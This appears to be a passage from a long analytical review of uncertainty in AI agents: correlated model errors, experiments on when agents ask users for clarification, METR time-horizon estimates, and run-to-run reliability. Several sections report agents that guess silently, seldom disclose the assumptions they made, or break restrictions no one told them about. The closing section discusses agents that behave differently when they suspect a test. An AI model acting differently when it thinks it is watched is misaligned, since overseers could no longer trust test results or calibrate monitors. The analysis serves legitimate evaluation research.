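When several agents work on a task, doubt can also disappear because they agree. Suppose three agents each choose the right Friday 80% of the time, and both dates are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and all three choose the 12th, the probability that they are right is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98%. If they always make the same mistakes, the probability is still 80%, which is below the 83% needed for the non-refundable booking in the earlier example. Their agreement would then not justify buying the ticket.

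Different language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. Using models from different companies therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

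In Kaddour and colleagues' programming tests, the three models' advance predictions also usually agreed, and when they agreed, they were usually wrong. Much of this agreement came from a shared tendency to predict success, so it was not evidence that a particular program worked.

Sharing confidence levels doesn't fix this unless the agents also know where each one came from. Suppose one agent starts with even odds on the 12th and finds evidence that raises its probability to 0.7. It tells a second agent, which has no evidence of its own and replies that it also puts the probability at 0.7. If the first agent treats the reply as independent evidence, its probability rises to 0.84, which is high enough to book the non-refundable ticket, even though the reply added no new evidence.

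Xia and colleagues describe systems in which agents attach confidences to their messages, or list what they still don't know, so that other agents can decide how much weight to give each message. They say the pattern of who talks to whom may strengthen, weaken or distort evidence as it passes between agents, but they consider the research on this preliminary. They also ask whose uncertainty a signal expresses, which matters here. If the second agent's reply recorded that its 0.7 came from the first agent, the first could recognise its own opinion and leave its probability unchanged.

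## Experiments on whether agents know when to ask

If a user doesn't say which Friday they mean, agents can't find out by consulting each other, so one of them has to ask the user. If missing instructions are a separate source of uncertainty that needs its own response, an agent that tracks them separately should ask when a request lacks something important and carry on otherwise.

### Making a request incomplete

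Most experimenters start with a complete task that a program can grade, then remove some of the information. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find the details in a request, then deleted one or two of them. A missing detail doesn't always matter. For example, deleting "cheapest" from a request for a flight on the 12th makes no difference if only one flight leaves that day. The researchers therefore ran agents on each shortened task. They counted a detail as critical if every run failed without it and as harmless if every run still succeeded.

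One set of tool-use tasks was chosen because leading models could solve the complete versions. Removing one detail cut GPT-5.2's success rate from 100% to 45%, and giving the model a tool to ask a simulated user questions raised it to 68%. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Pu and colleagues also tried making details vague, for example by replacing a file's name with "the file". This could be harder for agents than deletion, because they often made a confident wrong assumption.

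Another approach is to write requests with several valid readings. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) did this with data-science tasks such as predicting how many bicycles people will hire. They renamed the target column "val_1", added an equally plausible "val_2", and told the agent to "predict value". Nothing in the request or the data shows which column is right.

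### Scoring a question

An agent that always asks will never miss an incomplete request, so a fair test also needs complete ones. *Recall* is the share of incomplete requests on which the agent asks. *Precision* is the share of its questions that concern incomplete requests. The usual summary is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If half of the requests are incomplete, an agent that asks every time has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A useful method should have a higher F1 than this.

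F1 treats all runs without a question alike. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which tests research agents, separates agents that state an assumption and continue from those that show no sign of noticing that information is missing. The difference matters when the user can still correct the assumption. For example, the message "I took Friday to mean the 12th" is much more useful before the agent pays for the ticket than afterwards.

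### A separate score for the request

Matsnev has the agent report two numbers at every step. The first, given before it chooses an action, is its uncertainty about the request. A rating of 0 means the request is fully specified, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent must ask the user if this number is 0.5 or higher. The second number is its confidence in the action. The agent keeps both numbers in memory, with a short explanation of each.

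The tests used WebShop, the simulated shop, and ALFWorld, the simulated household, with information removed from half of the requests. Shopping requests lost details such as colour and material, and household requests lost the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about a shortened request received the full version. Matsnev compared an agent that used the two scores with two agents that used a single confidence score. One of these discarded the score after each step, and the other kept it in memory, as in AUQ. All three agents were allowed to ask.

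The table averages the results for five models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model attempted 100 tasks with each method. Accuracy is the share of tasks on which the agent correctly decided whether to ask.

| Method | WebShop F1 | WebShop accuracy | ALFWorld F1 | ALFWorld accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, forgotten | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| One score, remembered | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
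| Two scores | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Asking every time | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

Matsnev reports the ALFWorld improvement as 73% over the forgotten score and 36% over the remembered one. But on WebShop the two-score method was no more accurate than chance, and only GLM-4.7 had a higher F1 than an agent that always asks. GPT-OSS-120B asked for clarification on roughly a quarter of the shortened requests and four fifths of the complete ones. The labels may partly explain these results, because they record only what the experimenter removed, and an ordinary shopping request can also leave out a size or style.

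The ALFWorld result is better evidence for the split. Average recall was 34% with the forgotten score and rose to 70%, while precision stayed just above 70%. If the agent had only become more likely to ask, a larger share of its questions would probably have been needless.

The comparison still changes both the scoring and the advice in the prompt. The two-score prompt tells the agent to be "meticulous" and to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option, while the other prompts only tell it to seek clarification if the goal is ambiguous. Giving the single-score agents the same advice would show how much of the gain comes from the second score.

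Better asking did not lead to more finished tasks, either. The two-score agent's average success rate was 10.3% on WebShop, compared with 10.0% using the forgotten score, and 37% on ALFWorld, compared with 41%. In runs where only the two-score agent failed, Matsnev found that it had often spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete.

### Choosing a question by its value

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, calculate which question to ask. Their system, SAGE-Agent, lists the tool calls that the user might want. A call's probability π(c) depends on how many of its parameters are still open and how many values each could take. A question q divides the calls into groups C₁, C₂ and so on, one for each possible answer. The value of the question is

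V(q) = Σₘ max over c in Cₘ of π(c) − max over all c of π(c).

The sum is the chance of making the right call after hearing the answer, and the last term is the chance of making it now.

Suppose a booking tool needs a date and a cabin class, and the user could want either of two dates and any of four classes. SAGE-Agent treats the eight combinations as equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/8. Learning the date would raise the probability of each remaining combination to 2/8, so asking for it has a value of 2/8 − 1/8 = 1/8. Learning the class would raise it to 4/8, so asking for that has a value of 4/8 − 1/8 = 3/8, and the agent asks about the class first. Asking for the date then has a value of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the agent asks that next.

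To avoid repetition, the agent subtracts 0.5 from a question's score for each time it has already asked about the same parameter. It stops asking when one call is probable enough, when the best question's score falls below a tenth of the leading call's probability, or when it runs out of questions.

This is a value-of-information rule with simplified utilities, in which every wrong call is equally bad. The agent therefore asks about the cabin before the date, although a ticket for the wrong day would usually do more harm. The rule also doesn't take into account that most people fly economy.

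Suri and colleagues built a test with 92 tools for jobs such as editing documents, trading shares and booking travel. On ambiguous requests, SAGE-Agent with GPT-4o, which uses a rule to choose its questions, made 59.7% of the required calls correctly and asked 1.39 questions per task. A simple agent with a tool for asking got 42.9% right with 2.68 questions. A stronger comparison agent, which had the same information as SAGE-Agent about the tools' parameters but no rule for choosing questions, got 55.7% right with 2.56 questions. The rule's clearest benefit was nearly halving the number of questions. SAGE-Agent still asked roughly one question per task when the request was already complete.

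They also used the probabilities to train small models to decide when to ask, call a tool, answer directly or decline. Rewarding confident calls and well-timed questions raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%. An ordinary reward raised it to 55.0%, so the probabilities account for about a third of the gain. These figures come from the best of three training runs.

### Asking the user or checking the world

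A user can tell an agent which day they want to travel, but the agent should look up the fare itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and found that 89% of the missing information was in the world and 11% was with the user. An agent that asked the user whenever it was uncertain would usually be asking for something it should look up.

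Their system samples five interpretations of what the user wants and estimates the probabilities of the agent's possible next actions under each. The entropy of the next action splits, as before, into the average entropy under a single interpretation and the mutual information between the action and the interpretation.

If three readings of the request lead to booking the 12th and two lead to booking the 19th, all the uncertainty is in the mutual information, so the agent asks the user. If every reading gives the same date but the agent needs prices to choose between two flights, all the uncertainty is within the readings, so it looks up the prices with its tools.

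Li and colleagues reverse the standard labels, which doesn't affect the calculation. They call the mutual information aleatoric and the remainder epistemic because the disagreement is between readings of the request rather than between settings of the model's parameters.

With the small model Qwen3-8B, the average success rate on retail and airline tasks was 17.4% without the system and 28.2% with it. Allowing only questions to the user gave 25.2%, and allowing only checks gave 22.9%. Allowing both seems to help, although the lead over questions alone is about five of the 165 tasks. When the researchers dropped the entropy calculation and just prompted a model to choose between asking, checking and acting, success was still 25.8%. SAGE-Agent reached 21.1% in the same test.

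The experiments are evidence against combining these two doubts into one number. They don't count against Bayesian theory, because a Bayesian belief state already represents the two separately.

### How current models behave

Older tests suggested that models were bad at recognising ambiguity. In one from 2024, the best model was right 57% of the time, close to chance. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models from that period on AmbigQA, a version of the search dataset in which more than half of the questions are ambiguous. Most of the models correctly labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but none sought clarification on more than about 5% of them when simply asked to answer. Many models also called clear questions ambiguous, so the 60–80% figure overstates how well they recognised ambiguity.

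Newer models also tend to guess. In the test with the two plausible columns, when the models had no way to ask, GPT-5.4 predicted the wrong column on 63% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 39%. Blind guessing would be wrong about half the time, so these figures don't show poor judgement about the column. But in their final answers, the agents told the user about the choice in at most 4% of cases, even when they had acknowledged the ambiguity in their reasoning.

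Stoisser and colleagues then let the agents ask one question before starting. GPT-5.4's average score had fallen from 0.61 to 0.32 when the column became ambiguous, and it rose to 0.52 when the agent could ask. How often agents asked depended heavily on the instructions. When told to ask sparingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the tasks with an ambiguous column and on none of the complete ones, which is nearly ideal. But under the same instructions, GPT-5.4 never asked on other tasks that left out how the predictions would be scored. No combination of model and instructions worked well on both kinds of task.

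Failing to ask about the scoring method mattered less than the recall of zero suggests. The chance to ask improved GPT-5.4's average score on those tasks by only 0.04, compared with 0.20 on tasks with an ambiguous column. The two kinds of task come from different benchmarks, so the comparison is rough. Still, a test that requires a question whenever a request is ambiguous doesn't account for how much the answer would help.

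Getting a model to ask more questions is easier than getting it to ask useful ones. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tested search agents with and without guidance on clarification. Guidance raised the average F1 for detecting ambiguity from 0.45 to 0.65 across ten models, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), the strategy that made GPT-5.4 ask the most reduced its score for incorrect assumptions on AmbigQA from 0.52 to 0.28. However, its score for repeated questions rose from 0.17 to 1.78, and its accuracy rose only from 0.30 to 0.32.

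Comparisons with people also need care. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reports that two people thought at least 96% of a sample of vague requests called for a question, while Qwen3.5-27B asked about 2% of the time. But the people saw the complete version of each request beside the vague one, so they knew what was missing.

### Simulated users

The users in these experiments are unusually helpful. Matsnev's user reveals the entire original request. Stoisser and colleagues' user always replies truthfully, and they describe the resulting gains as an upper bound on what an agent could recover. Li and colleagues train their system with a stricter simulated user, who gives details only in response to precise, relevant questions.

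Real users may misread the calendar, not know the answer or stop replying. In the earlier flight example, an answer that was right 90% of the time was worth less than half as much as a perfectly reliable one. Pu and colleagues also list interruptions, waiting for a reply and lost trust as drawbacks of asking, but they leave it to future work to weigh these against the benefits. The experiments therefore show that agents can use missing facts once they have them, but provide less evidence about how often a real agent should interrupt its user.

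### Restrictions that nobody mentioned

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3, on 48 computer tasks. They removed the goal, the context needed to achieve it, or the restrictions on what the agent may do. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and obeyed all the original restrictions. Nobody answered the agents' questions during the runs. To estimate how answers would have affected the results, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the task with nothing removed.

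| Missing from the request | Finished the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents that don't know the goal often get stuck, which gives them a reason to ask. They can finish a task without knowing about a restriction, so when one was missing, the agents finished as often as usual and broke rules they had never seen. The estimated gain of 3.2 points implies that they asked in only about 4% of the runs with a missing restriction.

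How often agents asked also depended on the software that connects a model to its tools. Agents asked in 27% of all incomplete runs with one such program, and in 9–11% with the other three. The tendency to ask is therefore partly a property of the whole system, not just the model.

The result exposes a gap in methods that choose from a list of questions, though it is debatable whether an agent should be blamed for breaking an unstated rule. For example, if a user forgets to mention that their employer forbids non-refundable tickets, SAGE-Agent could fill in every field of the booking tool, calculate that no further question is worth asking, and buy a non-refundable ticket.

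## Observations of agents on long tasks and in real use

Huang and colleagues could tell which restrictions their agents had broken because they had removed those restrictions from the requests. In ordinary use, nobody has a complete version of the request to check the agent's actions against. Records of long tasks and real use cover newer models and harder jobs than most experiments do, but the people who compile them have much less control over the conditions.

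### Task length as a measure of ability

The best-known records come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures difficulty by how long people take, and agents are usually several times faster.

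GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, reached about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the agent could already do most of the tasks, and few of the rest were long. METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with that set of tasks. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the update added much longer tasks and found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

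The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks in the earlier set, because too few people succeeded or the timings were unusable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler calculated how this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

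Some of the selection effects bias the horizons in opposite directions. METR's average completion times leave out people who failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. But the people METR hires don't know the project beforehand, so they take longer than an employee would, which makes the horizons look longer.

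The difficulty added by each doubling of task length also varies. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A horizon is also a poor forecast for any particular task. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast of 50% for each of these tasks would be well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. If half of the runs in the mixed third succeed, a forecaster who knew which third each task belonged to would have a Brier score of about 0.08. By this estimate, two thirds of the uncertainty is about what GPT-5 can do, and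 a few trial runs could remove it. Two thirds is probably a little too high, because six successes in six runs don't establish that an agent always succeeds. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would succeed in all six about half the time.

### A constant chance of failing

Ord (2025) proposed a very simple explanation of METR's early data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. This is the constant hazard from survival analysis, with minutes of human time in place of steps. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon h is the half-life. The length at which the agent succeeds with probability s is

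t(s) = h × ln(s) / ln(0.5).

For a success rate of 90%, this is only 15% of h.

Ord dropped the hypothesis in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains that Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, to the same kind of data. Its extra parameter, k, is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 if it rises. The formula for t(s) is the same except that the fraction is raised to the power 1/k. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. For humans, k was about 0.37.

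The choice of curve matters most for high success rates. The table applies both curves to an agent with GPT-5's horizon.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.6 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 50% | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 7 seconds |

The bottom row is very unreliable. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, yet gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. A company therefore can't use these curves to find out whether an agent can buy tickets with one error in a hundred.

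### Recovery, or a mix of easy and hard tasks

If agents can repair their mistakes, the hazard should fall as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake in each minute of a task. After a mistake, each further minute brings a 5% chance of repairing it and a 1% chance of ruining the run permanently. The run succeeds if no mistake is left unrepaired when the task ends. Very short tasks leave no time for repairs, so each extra minute lowers the success rate by about 1%. On long tasks, the agent repairs most mistakes, so each extra minute lowers the success rate by only about 0.15%. The agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. Without repairs, those rates would be 55% and under 1%.

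However, Zhao proved that a mix of easy and hard tasks bends the curve in the same direction even if no agent ever repairs anything. METR runs each task several times, so its data can be used to separate the two explanations. If an agent's hazard on a task is constant, succeeding in four runs out of four is as likely as succeeding in one run of a task four times as long. The length at which all four runs succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the hazard falls during a task, that length should be less than a quarter of the ordinary horizon.

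Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs by Merlet Echavarría, in which the four-run horizon was on average only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. In Zhao's model this corresponds to k of about 1.6, so the hazard would be rising, the opposite of what Hamilton's curves suggested. Another 2026 analysis that Zhao cites also corrected for differences between tasks and got values of k above 1.

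I would not rely much on the rise either, because the argument depends on long tasks being no harder than short ones at the start.

Zhao's own experiments showed otherwise, and the longer lists in the longer prompts seemed to be the biggest reason. In five comparisons on one of the two models, estimates based only on final outcomes also gave a steeper rise than estimates based on the steps within runs. So at least part of the apparent rise probably comes from long tasks being harder from the start. Final outcomes alone can't show whether an agent gets safer or more error-prone as it proceeds. That requires checking runs of different lengths at the same point along the way.

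### Random variation and systematic error

Repeated runs also show how much an agent's failures depend on chance. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a strong agent built on GPT-5 attempted each of a set of computer tasks ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of them but all ten times on only about 36%, so it was inconsistent on about 42%. The paper traces such inconsistency to chance events during execution, ambiguity in the request and variation in the agent's own behaviour. Only some of this is noise, since the user could, for instance, remove ambiguity in the request.

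*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates three kinds of consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions in a similar order, and use similar amounts of money and computation. An agent that fails every time has perfect outcome consistency, so outcome consistency needs to be reported with a success rate. Consistent actions matter to anyone who audits the agent, because a run that reaches the right result by an unusual route may also fail in an unusual way.

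*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides error into systematic and random parts with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake, and variance is inconsistency between runs. The share of the error that comes from variance is the *error-incoherence*. For example, two flight agents might each book the wrong day in 30% of runs. The first has the same 30% chance of failing on every request. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, its squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so its error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.30 = 70%. The second always reads "next Friday" as the nearer Friday and fails on exactly the requests where the user meant the later one. Its variance is zero, so all of its error is bias.

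The difference determines what an operator can do about failures. Running the first agent three times and taking a majority vote would cut its failures from 30% to about 22%, and disagreement between the runs would be a useful warning. The second agent's runs never disagree, so a vote changes nothing and the operator gets no warning. Semantic entropy has the same limitation with single answers.

*The Hot Mess of AI* includes a synthetic environment in which variance comes to dominate the error as models grow. If this held for agents in general, repeating runs would become more informative with larger models. But Zhao reports that in METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted if runs were independent. METR's tasks are well specified, which removes one source of variation found in ordinary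 requests.

### Agents at work

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how its own researchers use coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, without anyone stepping in, agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

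These figures fall more slowly with length than a constant hazard would predict. If the longer tasks take twice as long on average, a success rate of 46% on the shorter ones would become 0.46², or 21%, on the longer ones under a constant hazard. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they may give an agent a six-hour task only when they expect it to succeed. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so part of the improvement could come from better choices about what to delegate. Success also varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed on 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running trained models).

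Succeeding half the time on tasks of around two to four hours is far short of METR's figure of a working week. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. At an 80% success rate, he estimates that METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data imply for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's imply. He derives the METR-style horizons from an index of performance on many benchmarks, so the exact ratios are not very reliable.

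Some gap is still to be expected. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a program can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. METR's scale also uses the time a capable newcomer would need, which could be several days for a job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours. Some delegated tasks may be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models attempted some of the research organisation Epoch AI's real work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but its staff knew what good work would look like.

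The amount of agent work also affects how much of a burden each question is. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. A person supervising four agents has less attention for each question than the simulated users in most experiments, who always answer at once. The Rundown AI also describes a case from Anthropic in which its model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. That was a sensible point to ask, since the earlier work was easy to undo. But Anthropic chose the example, and it doesn't show how often Claude asks at the right moment.

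Real use can also show how one mistake spreads. In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. Someone who had treated the three withdrawn results as independent would have overestimated the chance that at least one would survive. Revision histories include only the errors that somebody found.

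### Agents that suspect a test

Tests predict real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both, and an agent may behave differently when it suspects a test. Suppose an agent's reasoning mentions in 95% of test runs that it might be in a test. Those runs may not show how it would behave in real use.

That figure alone wouldn't show that suspicion changed the agent's behavior. But we could learn little from the test about how the agent behaves when it suspects nothing. Only 50 of 1,000 runs would be free of suspicion. If the agent asked the user a question in 10% of those, the standard error of that rate would be about 4 percentage points. Those 50 runs would also be unrepresentative, because they would come from the scenarios that looked least like tests.

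A model's suspicion that it is being tested also makes models harder to compare. If a newer model breaks fewer rules than an older one in the same test, but mentions more often that it might be in a test, it may be safer, or it may behave better when it suspects a test. The lower rate is consistent with both explanations. If the testers chose the scenario because an agent had already gone wrong in it, the rates would also be a poor guide to how often the models break rules in ordinary tasks.

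Sequential Bayesian decision theory can treat whether a run is a test as one more hidden fact in the agent's belief state, but this fact creates a problem for anyone using the test results. Calibrating a monitor on test runs assumes that real runs are exchangeable with them. If the agent behaves differently when it sees signs of a test, that assumption fails even when the tasks are identical. More test runs would then make the estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in real use.
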